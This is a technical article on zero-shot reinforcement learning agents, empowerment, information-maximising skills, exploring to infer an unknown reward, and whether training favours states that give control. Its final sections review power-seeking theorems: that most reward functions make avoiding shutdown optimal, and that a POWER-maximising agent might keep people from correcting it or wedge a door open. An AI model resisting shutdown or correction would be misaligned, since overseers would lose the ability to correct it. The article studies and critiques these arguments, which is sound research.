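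Klyubin and colleagues placed a box that the agent could push on their open grid. When the agent sensed only its own position, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. When it also sensed the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could reach the same cell with the box in different places. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent sensed it, because it blocked some paths.

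The same distinction applies to average optimal value. If rewards depend only on the agent's position, the pushable box doesn't raise the average, but an obstacle still matters because it affects which positions the agent can reach. An FB agent whose B receives only position, as in Touati and Ollivier's Ms. Pacman test, would estimate this restricted kind of control.

Without such a restriction, empowerment can favour control that nobody needs. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that decides what a person's controls do. The robot can make the controls operate seven switches that are irrelevant to the person's goals, or it can make them let the person reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the useful controls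 give 3.70. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave all four goals out of reach. If the prior includes only the four goals, average optimal value is 0 with the switches and positive with the useful controls.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with individual power, which adds up the probabilities of attaining each possible goal if the person pursued it. They tested 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The definitions imply that, in this one-step setting, individual power ranks states in the same order as average optimal value with one randomly placed goal. Its rank correlation with empowerment was 0.58, so the two measures put a pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time. Ruiz-Serra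 and colleagues point out that their test favours agreement because it contains no irrelevant switches.

### VISR: learning features from information

Some agents use an information measure as a training objective. VISR, introduced in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, trains a family of policies π_z and chooses the features φ to maximise the mutual information between z and the states that π_z visits. For example, if each z sends the agent in a different compass direction, an observer can infer z from where the agent ends up, which would be impossible if every policy led to the same place.

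In practice, as Ollivier points out, VISR alternates between policies and features in much the same way as the algorithm that trains on the zero-shot loss directly. Increasing φ(s)·z in the states that π_z visits also increases information because of how VISR models the probability of z given a state. The exact probability is too hard to compute, so VISR assumes it is proportional to exp(φ(s)·z), which is highest when z points in the same direction as φ(s). The average logarithm of this modeled probability, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the mutual information. Since VISR gives φ(s) and z a length of 1, the bound equals a constant plus the average of φ(s)·z.

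The same average appears in Ollivier's formula for the zero-shot loss under white noise, which is why Ollivier says that VISR "almost" optimises expected performance on later tasks. This was surprising because VISR was designed without reference to later tasks.

The two differ only in normalisation. In Ollivier's formula, z is drawn from N(0, C⁻¹), where C is the average of φφᵀ over the data, so the length of φ does not matter. VISR instead draws z uniformly from the unit sphere and gives φ(s) a length of 1 in every state. It needs this restriction because rescaling φ would otherwise change its objective without changing any behaviour.

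If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, all directions of z are equally likely under both rules and the objectives differ only by a constant factor. But unit-length features do not guarantee such a C. Suppose two uncorrelated features have average squares of 0.9 and 0.1. Under Ollivier's rule, the typical weight on the weaker feature is three times as large as that on the stronger one, while VISR gives them equal typical weights. VISR therefore trains less on tasks in which the weaker feature dominates. (This example is a deduction from the two rules.)

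VISR's rule also excludes features that are zero at most states, which are optimal under white noise in the case with one feature described earlier. A single VISR feature has to be 1 or −1 everywhere, so it can only divide the states into two groups. (This too is a deduction.)

Ollivier's result also connects the information objective to average optimal value. If z could encode every reward, the lowest possible zero-shot loss would be the negative of the average optimal value of the starting states. With a short z, the agent achieves only part of that value. In the earlier case with 100 states and one feature, it achieved 0.56 of a possible 2.51.

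### What information-maximising skills leave out

VISR belongs to a group of methods that learn a set of policies, or skills, by making them easy to tell apart. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that such a set does not, in general, contain an optimal policy for every reward.

In their argument, each policy's occupancy is a point in space, with one coordinate per state. The occupancies an agent can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Since return is linear in occupancy, every reward has an optimal policy at a corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward. A set of skills that is complete for all rewards therefore needs a policy at every corner.

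The mutual information between skills and states equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each skill's occupancy from the average occupancy of all the skills. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To maximise the mutual information, the learner uses only the policies whose occupancies diverge most from the average occupancy. These lie at corners, so every skill is optimal for some reward, but corners closer to the average get no skill.

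For example, suppose the agent has three levers, each of which sends it permanently to X, Y or Z.

| Lever | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Using levers 1 and 2 equally often gives 0.9 bits of information. Their outcome distributions each diverge from the average distribution by 0.9 bits, while that of lever 3 diverges by only 0.06. An information-maximising learner therefore never uses lever 3, although it is the best choice if the only reward is at Z. Removing lever 3 would leave empowerment at 0.9 bits, but average optimal value with normally distributed rewards would fall from 0.512 to 0.508 per step, because lever 3 is occasionally the best choice.

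Eysenbach and colleagues show that the learner can find far fewer skills than there are corners. Unless the corners happen to lie at equal divergence from a common centre, it finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states, no matter how many it has room for. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, the learner would find at most ten skills for up to about a million corners. Including actions in the information measure, or training a policy for each single-state reward, does not find every corner either.

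In the fork, the learner keeps all four behaviours from S. It goes to A in 27% of runs and to each of B, C and D in 24%, which gives 1.69 bits. The probabilities differ slightly because runs to B, C and D all pass through H, which makes them a little harder to tell apart.

### The best start for the worst reward

Although the skills do not cover every reward, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their average occupancy is the best starting point in a particular sense. Suppose an agent starts with occupancy d₀, sees a reward and changes its occupancy to d. Its cost is

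(best possible return − return of d) + divergence of d from d₀,

with returns measured per step. The agent picks the d with the lowest cost, while an adversary picks the reward that makes this cost as high as possible. The average occupancy of the information-maximising skills is the d₀ with the lowest worst-case cost, and that cost equals the maximum mutual information.

The adversary can make rewards so large that even a small shortfall in return is a large loss. The agent then has to move almost all the way to the optimal corner, so the worst reward is one whose corner is furthest from d₀. The best starting point minimises the distance to its furthest corner, and maximising mutual information finds that point. In the fork, the furthest corner from the learner's average occupancy is 1.69 bits away. If the starting policy chose all four destinations equally often, A would be 1.8 bits away.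 If it always went to A, the divergence to B would be infinite, because it would never visit B.

The result assumes a finite environment, rewards that depend only on the state, and a learner that can give any probability to any policy and finds the exact maximum. It also assumes that the agent adapts by changing its occupancy directly, in a single exact step, without collecting data or working out which policy produces the new occupancy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic, since ordinary algorithms adjust a policy's parameters and discover the effect on occupancy by acting. A practical network also cannot represent every policy, and they leave open whether such a network learns fewer distinct skills and how this affects the average occupancy.

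## What a trained agent does while its reward is unknown

The average occupancy of information-maximising skills is a good place to start when the reward could be anything, but the usual zero-shot agent has no such starting behaviour. Its policy takes a task vector z as an input, so it cannot act until someone supplies one. Without a reward the choice of z is arbitrary, and the obvious choices lead to quite different behaviour. (Unless a sentence names a source, the calculations and arguments in this section are deductions from the definitions.)

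### A task vector of zero

Under both successor features and forward-backward (FB) representations, z = 0 if the reward is 0 everywhere or if the features do not capture it at all. Every action then has the value F(s, a, 0)·0 = 0, so all actions tie in every state. The policy is defined to take an action with the highest value, and Touati and Ollivier specify only that ties "may be broken any way".

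In practice, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Functions that find the largest of several numbers usually return the first one when several are equal, so the agent at the fork always goes to whichever of A or H the program lists first. If the program breaks ties at random, the agent goes to A half the time. During training, Touati and Ollivier use a softmax policy, which gives equal probability to actions of equal value, so they describe z = 0 as the uniform policy.

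When z = 0, every action has an estimated value of exactly 0, whatever the errors in F, because the estimate is F multiplied by z. Network error does matter for robots with continuous actions, where a separate network outputs a movement even when z = 0. If training used only vectors of a fixed length, that network has never received a z near 0, and its training doesn't determine what the movement will be, so a robot that stands still in this case hasn't learned to wait for instructions.

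### A constant reward

A reward of 1 in every state is just as uninformative, since every policy in the fork earns 10. With an exact representation, both steps from S have value 10 and the agent is again indifferent. But z is no longer zero, so the tie depends on two different sums being equal, and a small error in F is enough to break it.

An approximate representation can make the agent prefer one destination even when the reward is the same everywhere. Suppose least squares fits a constant reward of 1 using the fork's random data and two features, warmth and light. The fitted reward is 0.87 at A, 0.57 at B, 1.43 at C and 0 at the other three states, so the agent goes to C. A constant reward of −1 reverses the signs, and the agent goes to D, the only destination with a fitted reward of 0.

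An FB agent with four dimensions, one for each absorbing state, makes a different mistake. If its representation ignores S and H, a constant reward of 1 makes A look better than B (9 against 8.1) because the agent starts collecting reward sooner. With a constant reward of −1, the agent goes to H to put off the losses. It does this only because its model leaves out the loss from passing through H, though an observer might think it values the choices there.

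Subtracting the average label before computing z would help. In an environment that never ends, adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the subtraction doesn't change the true ranking of policies. It also turns a constant reward into the zero reward, so the agent again just breaks ties.

### Task vectors of fixed length

Many agents rescale z before they pass it to the policy. Bagot and colleagues follow the standard practice of giving it length √d, where d is the number of features. BLS, the ranking-based method of Tu and colleagues, rescales z to length 1 after every gradient descent step. Rescaling is usually harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best policy. But rescaling discards the original length of z, which can indicate how much information the agent has about its reward.

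Suppose the true reward is 0 everywhere, but the labels contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The agent has 10,000 labelled states, and its features are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. Each entry of z then has a standard deviation of 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001. Rescaling z to length √d multiplies it by about 10,000. The result points in a random direction, so the agent pursues a random task just as it would a carefully specified one.

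A policy that always takes the highest-valued action would do the same without rescaling, because it depends only on the direction of z. Rescaling matters for agents such as soft FB, where a short z produces nearly random actions and a long one produces a strong preference for the highest-valued actions. If z is exactly 0, rescaling divides by zero, and the result again depends on the program. One safeguard would be to compare the length of z before rescaling with the length that noise alone would produce, here about 0.0001√d.

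### If the agent never learns its reward

The mean-reward theorem states that when an agent cannot tell a group of rewards apart, its best policy is the optimal policy for their mean. An agent with no information about its reward cannot tell any rewards apart, so its best policy is the optimal one for the mean of the whole prior. Ollivier notes that the theorem also holds when z contains noise. An agent with unreliable reward labels should therefore rely more on the prior mean.

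Under the white-noise and Dirichlet priors, the mean reward is 0 everywhere, so all policies are equally good. They are also equally good under the single-goal prior, because the goal's reward of 1/ρ(x) cancels the probability of drawing x as the goal, making the mean reward 1 at every state.

This indifference depends on the scaling. If each goal had a reward of 1 instead of 1/ρ(x), the mean reward at x would be ρ(x). In the fork, going to A would then be worth 0.45 × 9 = 4.05, compared with 1.13 for going to B, C or D. The agent would go to A, the most common state in its data.

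The agent gains nothing by keeping other choices available for later under any of these priors, because the theorem assumes that it commits to one policy permanently. Ollivier points out that the resulting policies are optimal only if the agent cannot adjust them later. Ollivier suggests that meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to adapt to new tasks, is probably a better solution for rewards that are not fully specified from the start.

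### If the agent learns its reward later

Now suppose that the agent in the fork has to move immediately but learns the whole reward function one step later. Let s₁ be the state it reaches. From there it can follow the optimal policy for the true reward r, so its expected return is

E[r(S)] + γ E[V*(s₁; r)],

where V*(s₁; r) is the best return from s₁ under r. The first term is the same for every action. The agent should therefore choose the action that leads to the highest average optimal value, the quantity used earlier to measure control.

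For independent standard normal rewards, this value is 0 at A and 7.6 at H. The agent should always go to H, which gives an expected return of 0.9 × 7.6 ≈ 6.9. If it had known the reward from the start, its expected return could have been about 8.6.

The standard ways of running a zero-shot agent without a reward do not lead to this choice. The table assumes an exact representation and the same normal rewards. After the first step, every agent learns the true reward and acts optimally.

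| First step from S | Goes to H | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average optimal value | 100% | 6.9 |
| Random z | 73.5% | 5.0 |
| z = 0, ties broken at random | 50% | 3.4 |
| z = 0, program always picks A | 0% | 0 |

An agent with a random z goes to A in 26.5% of runs. As the discount factor approaches 1, the delay on the way to B, C and D stops mattering and the share becomes exactly a quarter, because A is then the best of four equally good destinations. The agent usually goes to H because three of the four possible targets lie behind it. It has no interest in being able to change its mind. (The share was about 20% in the earlier calculation with white noise, which gives the common state A smaller rewards.)

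Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study how an agent should act when it learns its reward after any random delay. Their example is a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait near many likely customers. They prove that the agent's expected return is the mean reward it collects until it learns its task, plus the discounted POWER of its state at that moment. POWER is the average optimal value of a state, excluding the reward at that state and expressed per step. If the mean reward is the same at every state, only the POWER term affects the agent's choice.

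The agent therefore needs control when it learns the reward, not just before. In the fork, if the agent learns the reward after two steps instead of one, H loses its advantage because the agent is already stuck in A, B, C or D. If the agent could wait at H, it should stay there until it learns the reward.

When the agent has a fixed chance p of learning the reward at each step, Turner and colleagues show that it can treat the wait as an ordinary task. The substitute reward for a state is

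(1 − p) × mean reward + p × average optimal value,

and the discount factor is (1 − p)γ. As p approaches 0, the agent simply maximises the mean reward, as in the previous case. With a larger p, it may give up some mean reward for control. Suppose that the mean reward at A is 0.5 instead of 0. Going to A is then worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, while going to H is worth 6.9p, because the agent has to choose blindly if it does not learn the reward there. It should go to H only if p is above about 66%.

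Since the substitute is a reward function, an FB agent could estimate average optimal value with its own networks, label states with those estimates as rewards, and compute a z for the task of staying ready. The match would be approximate because the discount factor is lower than in training. The usual formulas for z do not include this step, so someone has to request it like any other task.

Doing so can have side effects. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent's behaviour does not affect when it learns the reward. They warn that without this assumption, an agent that maximises its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it, or wander so far away that they cannot easily reach it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that an agent with a reward for future tasks also has an incentive to interfere with events that would make those tasks harder. For example,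 it might wedge open a door that someone is about to close. To prevent this, the paper compares the agent with a baseline policy and ignores future tasks that would have become impossible under the baseline anyway.

### Finding the reward by acting

In the delayed-reward problem, someone eventually tells the agent the whole reward function. But often the agent sees only the reward of the state it is in, for example when a user reacts to what it has just done. Touati and Ollivier suggest running the exploration policy again for some time and averaging r·B over the states it visits. Bagot and colleagues object that the only such policy available is usually random and may take very long to reach the relevant places. It would also explore properties that the agent cannot use, such as different speeds when the features describe position but not speed.

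Their method, USF-UCB, explores with the policies the agent already has. The name combines universal successor features with upper confidence bound, a rule for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. The trained networks stay fixed. After each step the agent updates an estimate ẑ of its task vector by least squares, from all the rewards it has seen:

V = λI + Σₖ φ(sₖ)φ(sₖ)ᵀ,  ẑ = V⁻¹ Σₖ φ(sₖ)rₖ.

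The matrix V records how often the agent has met each combination of features. Its inverse V⁻¹ is the uncertainty matrix, which is large in directions the agent has rarely met. The term λI, with a small positive λ, ensures that the inverse exists and pulls the estimate towards 0 when there is little data. The agent then runs the policy for the z that maximises

ψ(s, z)·ẑ + c √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z)).

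The first term is the agent's estimate of that policy's return. The second is a bonus, weighted by c, for policies that spend their time in states with unfamiliar features.

Suppose the agent starts each run at H in the fork and has one feature for each of B, C and D, with λ = 1 and c = 1. V is then diagonal, and each diagonal entry is 1 plus the number of steps recorded in that state. If the agent goes to any one of the three states, it spends 9 discounted units of time there.

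| Destination | Steps recorded | Estimated reward | Estimated return | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 99 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The agent goes to D. If it finds no reward there in 24 steps, the bonus for D falls to 1.8, and on the next run the agent tries C. If C keeps giving a reward of about 0.2 per step, C's sum drops to about 3.5 once the agent has recorded 24 steps there. From then on the agent goes to B.

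Until the agent finds a reward, ẑ is 0 and only the bonus affects its choices. Rewards of 0 are still useful because each one adds to V, which sends the agent somewhere else. The agent prefers rarely visited states because of its selection rule, not its training. Only visits since it started looking for its reward affect this preference, so it doesn't favor a state that was rare in the training data unless the features distinguish that state from others.

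The rule does not favour control either. If the agent starts at S with one feature per state, it first chooses A, which it can reach soonest and therefore occupy longest. This is reasonable if the agent can start again, but in a single run it would be stuck at A. Going to H would not help much either, because the agent can see the reward at B, C or D only by entering that state, and it cannot leave afterwards. If the rewards are independent with mean 0, going to A and going to H both have an expected return of 0. The options at H are valuable only if the agent learns about their rewards before choosing.

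### The 9 by 9 grid

Bagot and colleagues tested USF-UCB in an empty grid of 81 cells, where the agent can move up, down, left or right. They tried two sets of nine features. One set indicates which of nine 3-by-3 blocks the agent is in. The other consists of Laplacian eigenfunctions, which vary smoothly across the grid. At each step the agent drew 10,000 random task vectors and kept the best one, because gradient descent gave unstable results.

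In the first test, which had no reward, the researchers compared 99 steps of USF-UCB with a random explorer and an exhaustive explorer that always heads for the least-visited neighbouring cell. USF-UCB reduced the uncertainty about its own features at least as fast as the exhaustive explorer, but it did not visit every cell. With block features, one cell in a block is as good as any other, so the agent had no reason to go into the corners. It would have difficulty finding a reward at a single corner cell, and its features could not represent such a reward properly.

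The bonus can also undervalue informative routes. It depends on the sum of the features along a route, and Laplacian features can be positive or negative. A route through regions of both signs would teach the agent about both, but its features may sum to nearly zero, which makes it look uninformative. Bagot and colleagues mention this cancellation as a weakness of their approximation.

In the second test, the agent had to identify ten random reward functions from observations with added noise of standard deviation 0.3. It could follow the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 samples, not many more than the 81 needed to label every cell once. But all ten rewards were exact combinations of the nine features. The researchers had also tuned the exploration weight by hand, keeping it at 1 for 50 steps and lowering it to reach 0 at step 150, so the schedule partly determined when the agent stopped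 exploring. They leave a formal bound on the agent's total losses to future work.

### Results on simulated robots

A very similar rule had already worked in larger environments. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpTI-BFM, which also estimates z by least squares and favours policies that could still earn a high reward. They tested it with an FB agent on four tasks each for a walker, a running cheetah and a quadruped. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it performed as well as an agent that had computed z from 50,000 labelled states.

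Rupf and colleagues also prove that the total return the agent loses over n episodes by not knowing z grows roughly in proportion to d√n, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof requires perfectly trained successor features and a reward within their span, and it covers only a version that changes z once per episode. In the experiments, changing z at every step improved performance faster.

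A simpler variant uses Thompson sampling, which avoids the optimistic rule's search for the best z. The agent draws its next z from a normal distribution over task vectors, with mean ẑ and a spread that depends on V⁻¹. Before the first reward, this draw is a random task vector. As observations accumulate, the draws concentrate around ẑ. The variant was clearly slower than the optimistic rule on the cheetah.

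The same method can follow a reward that changes. Rupf and colleagues gradually raised or lowered the walker's target speed after the agent had settled on a fixed one. The standard method adapted poorly because old observations still dominated its estimate. Giving them less weight solved this, but if their weight fell too quickly, the estimate stayed too uncertain and the agent could settle on poor behaviour.

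### Meta-learning with a zero-shot agent

These rules explore in a fixed way, whatever tasks the agent is likely to receive. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on many tasks and adds up its score over several episodes of each. The agent can learn to accept a low score in an early episode if what it discovers raises its score later. Such training could in principle teach it to go to H and wait for its reward, if the training tasks reward this. However, people have to write many training rewards, and the agent may fail on a kind of reward that was not among them.

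*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* combines the two approaches in a method called MetaBFM. Its policy maximises

(1 − α) × (value under z) + α × Q_R,

where Q_R predicts future rewards of another kind, a mixture with weight β on the actual task reward and 1 − β on a curiosity reward. Training varies α and β, so a person can set them afterwards. With both at 0, MetaBFM is an ordinary zero-shot agent that infers z by Thompson sampling. With both at 1, it follows the rewards it observes, as a meta-learning agent does. With α = 1 and β = 0, it explores.

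The curiosity reward is higher in places the agent has not visited during its current series of episodes. The reward also includes the agent's error in predicting what happens next, which encourages it to learn how a new environment works. An ordinary zero-shot agent trained in several environments tends to average over them, so MetaBFM adds a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience. When the hidden rewards in a 5 by 5 grid were sparse, exploring first and then switching to the inferred z did better than using z throughout.

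Having both modes helped when the test rewards differed from the training rewards. In one experiment, MetaBFM trained on 10,000 variations of a walker's body, always with the same reward for walking forward. Its reward-following mode walked forward about as well as a standard meta-learning agent, and better than its zero-shot mode. The standard agent failed to respond to new rewards for walking backward, crouching and walking in a crouch, while MetaBFM's zero-shot mode kept improving long after the two episodes for which it had trained.

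In robot-arm manipulation, MetaBFM matched the standard agent on the 45 training tasks, but neither its reward-following nor its zero-shot mode could solve five new ones. The zero-shot mode did learn to reach hidden positions in all 50 environments, while the other two modes stayed near chance. The agent had already visited these positions while exploring, so the task required no unfamiliar movements. These experiments also used only one training run.

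The amount of randomness in Thompson sampling also affected performance. On the 45 training tasks, with a low setting, the zero-shot mode's estimate settled early and performance stopped improving. A higher setting made the second episode worse, but performance rose steadily for 25 episodes. People have to choose this setting along with α and β. According to the paper, practical use may require validation tasks, or a rule that adjusts α and β while the agent runs.

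## Whether training favours states that give more control

Control is useful for almost any reward, so one might suspect that an agent trained on every reward ends up preferring control for its own sake. The suspicion can be written as an argument:

1. Training maximises the optimal value averaged over rewards.
2. That average is higher in states that give more control.
3. Training improves whatever it can change.
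4. It can change which states the agent occupies.
5. Therefore, training favours states that give more control.

(Unless a sentence names a source, the calculations and arguments in this section are deductions from the definitions, not published results.)

### Where the argument fails

Training roughly maximises the average. Ollivier's algorithm does this directly, as far as a short task vector allows. A forward-backward (FB) agent does it indirectly, if its successor measures are accurate.

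Average optimal value usually rises with control, but it also depends on which rewards are common. With the independent standard normal rewards used earlier, this average is 0 at A and 7.6 at H. Training improves what it can change, though FB may not converge.

The weak premise is that training can change which states the agent occupies. Apart from chance, a run depends on where it starts and which policy the agent follows. The starting states come from a fixed distribution that no network parameter affects. If training could change the starting state, it would shift it away from A, because the average optimal value is 8.6 at S and 0 at A.

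Training does change the policies, and these determine the later states. But the loss judges each policy only on the rewards that select it. For a reward of 1 at A alone, going to A earns 9 and going to H earns nothing. H would be useful for a reward at B, but that fact appears nowhere in the return for this reward. Leaving out the reward at the current state, which the agent can't influence, training maximises

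γ E over r of [max over s′ of V*(s′; r)],

where s′ is the next state and V*(s′; r) is the best return from there. A preference for control would instead come from

γ max over s′ of [E over r of V*(s′; r)].

In the fork, the first expression is 8.6 and the second is 6.9. An agent that went to H for every reward would therefore do worse in training, and training would push it back towards A for the 26.5% of rewards that make A the better destination.

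Whether the maximum is taken before or after the average depends on whether the agent knows its reward when it chooses. If a fault kept z from the part of the network that acts in S but not from the part that acts in H, the agent would have to make the same choice at S for every reward, and the best choice would be H. A milder version could occur in a working network that is too small to separate two similar task vectors at S but can separate them at H. Training would then pick the step with the higher average return over both, which gives H an advantage. H has no such advantage if z is too short to distinguish the two rewards, because the agent then can't tell them apart at H either.

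An agent with a fixed reward can also value having options when the environment is uncertain. If one of several doors is locked at random, and the agent can't see which until it arrives, it will prefer a junction with three routes to its goal over a corridor with one. It values the extra routes only because they lead to its own goal, so it gains nothing from routes to other goals.

### Most policies keep options open

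Most of the policies in the fork go to H, although no single policy pursues control for its own sake. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind. They take any reward function and consider every version of it made by moving the same rewards to different states. An action "tends" to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the alternative.

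Suppose the rewards at A, B, C and D are 5, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, so the length of the route does not matter. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards. The 5 is at A in six of them and at B, C or D, which the agent reaches through H, in the other 18, so going to H is optimal in 75% of cases. The percentage is the same for any four different numbers.

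For agents that discount the future, the theorem needs a stricter symmetry. The options after one action must contain an exact copy of the options after the other, with the same delays. The fork does not meet this condition, because A is one step from S while B, C and D are two steps away. It would meet the condition if a corridor state W lay between S and A. Swapping the rewards of W and H, and those of A and B, would then turn any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right, so at least half of the versions would favour going right, whatever the discount factor.

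An important application is shutdown, which Turner and colleagues model as an absorbing state, like A. When the agent maximises average reward and other final states are available, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping a nearby ghost, because the player can reach many more final states by staying alive.

These theorems show how many rewards favour states that give more control, but not how much an agent would give up for that control. A state can have a high average optimal value even if most rewards favour going elsewhere, because a few very large rewards can raise the average. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which moving to the state with more POWER, their rescaled version of average optimal value, is a detour for most rewards. The theorems also do not imply that an agent will avoid passing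 through a state with few options, or that it will wait in one with many.

### Retargetable agents

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that an agent need not be optimal to tend to seek power. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every parameter setting that favours the first set can be rearranged into one that favours the second. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

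In their Pac-Man example, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. If a set of utilities makes death the best outcome, swapping death's utility with that of the cherry or the apple gives two sets that favour survival, so at least twice as many settings favour survival as death. The procedure does not have to maximise anything. For instance, one of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable.

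A zero-shot agent is a literal case of this, with z as the parameter. In the fork with the features warmth and light, the agent goes to A if the weight on warmth is positive and more than nine times the weight on light. Swapping the two weights in any such z makes the agent go through H instead. If the direction of z is random, the agent goes through H in about 73% of runs, even though its two features cannot express most rewards.

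Retargetability also depends on what the agent has learned. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an early algorithm called DQN could not learn to leave the first room, so changing the reward for items elsewhere could not make it leave. Likewise, a zero-shot agent whose data contained no step from S to H would have no sound basis for choosing H, whatever its z. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since an agent is useful partly because it can be redirected to new outcomes.

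The result also depends on whether the parameter changes the agent's preferences over immediate actions or over distant outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. If only one of them avoided death, an agent that chose by the immediate reward of each action would die under most parameter settings, while an agent that chose by distant outcomes would survive under most of them.

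### A tendency or a drive

One objection is that people do not choose rewards by shuffling numbers among states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of a reward are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. Similarly, if users nearly always ask a zero-shot agent for A, it will nearly always go to A.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) offer a partial reply in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider an agent that has learned a reward function consistent with its behaviour in training, then enters entirely new states. Rewards in those states had no effect on training, so shuffling them leaves the reward function consistent with that behaviour. If one new state is shutdown and the agent can reach n others that it can revisit repeatedly, at least n/(n + 1) of the consistent reward functions favour avoiding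 shutdown, or at least 90% when n is nine.

The result assumes non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a finite environment from which the agent cannot return to familiar states. It also assumes that training picks one of the consistent reward functions at random. The last assumption does not fit a zero-shot agent, because when someone labels only part of the environment, the fitted reward elsewhere is φ·z, which they can compute and inspect before running the policy.

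A related objection is that training with a reward does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues that reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has raised this as a general caution against applying theorems about optimal policies to trained ones. The objection is weaker here because a zero-shot policy is built to choose the action with the highest estimated value for z, so its objective is known even if the estimates are wrong.

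The most important objection to a supposed drive for power comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the use of these theorems in arguments about catastrophic risk. His later *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank, because other things matter to him too. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

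Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the idea for an agent that maximises a randomly drawn utility function over final outcomes. If one choice offers every outcome another does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. It is certain to do so only if the larger set of outcomes extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money might for someone who could use it for any purpose. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

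Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Going to H gives up A, so H does not offer everything that A does. One can still compare the number of outcomes, but Tarsney's general result for such comparisons guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. Tarsney concludes that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, although the prediction becomes stronger for agents that could gain nearly absolute power.

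To distinguish a tendency from a drive in a zero-shot agent, one can hold the reward fixed and measure how much of it the agent would give up for control. Suppose the reward is 1 at A, b at B and zero elsewhere. Going to A earns 9 and going to B earns 8.1b, so a perfectly trained agent switches to H when b exceeds 1.11. Adding a hundred more unrewarded destinations behind H would greatly increase the control H offers, but the switching point would stay at 1.11, so the agent gives up no reward for options it will not use.

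### Features, data and errors

A preference could still enter through the learned features. In Ollivier's formula for the zero-shot loss, raising φ·z at a state lowers the loss in proportion to the time π_z spends there (its occupancy). Features therefore grow at states where some policy can stay. In the fork, no policy can give H an occupancy above 0.09, while A can reach 0.9. At these maximum occupancies, the same increase in φ·z lowers the loss ten times as much at A as at H, even though H offers more choices. If the agent could wait at H, its maximum occupancy there would also be 0.9, whether H had three exits or only one.

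The features can still produce behaviour that looks like a preference for H. When an agent with a single feature is trained with the white-noise prior on the fork's random data, the feature with the lowest loss is positive at one of B, C and D, negative at another and zero everywhere else. One sign of z sends the agent to, say, B and the other sends it to C, so it passes through H in every run. The feature is zero at H because both policies spend the same amount of time there.

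The cause is that B, C and D are rare in the data, which gives them larger rewards under white noise. If all six states were equally common, the best single feature would contrast A with one of the other three destinations, and the agent would go to A half the time, even though the number of choices at H would be the same.

Some exploration rules bias data collection towards rare states, and others towards common ones. Armengol Urpí and colleagues instead choose tasks by how uncertain each task's value is. These rules determine what the agent learns about, but they do not reward its policies for control.

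Collecting data without resets can leave an agent with data mostly from states that give it no control, even though one might expect control to matter more when each task starts where the last one ended. In the fork, an agent that is never reset gets stuck in A, B, C or D after at most two steps, and all its data from then on come from a state with no choices.

A reversible environment is more favourable. Suppose four rooms surround a hub, each one step from it, and the agent gets a new random target room every ten steps. The agent passes through the hub after three quarters of the changes, but spends only 7.5% of its time there. Once it reaches a target room, it stays there until the target changes, whereas an agent preparing for the next target might wait in the hub.

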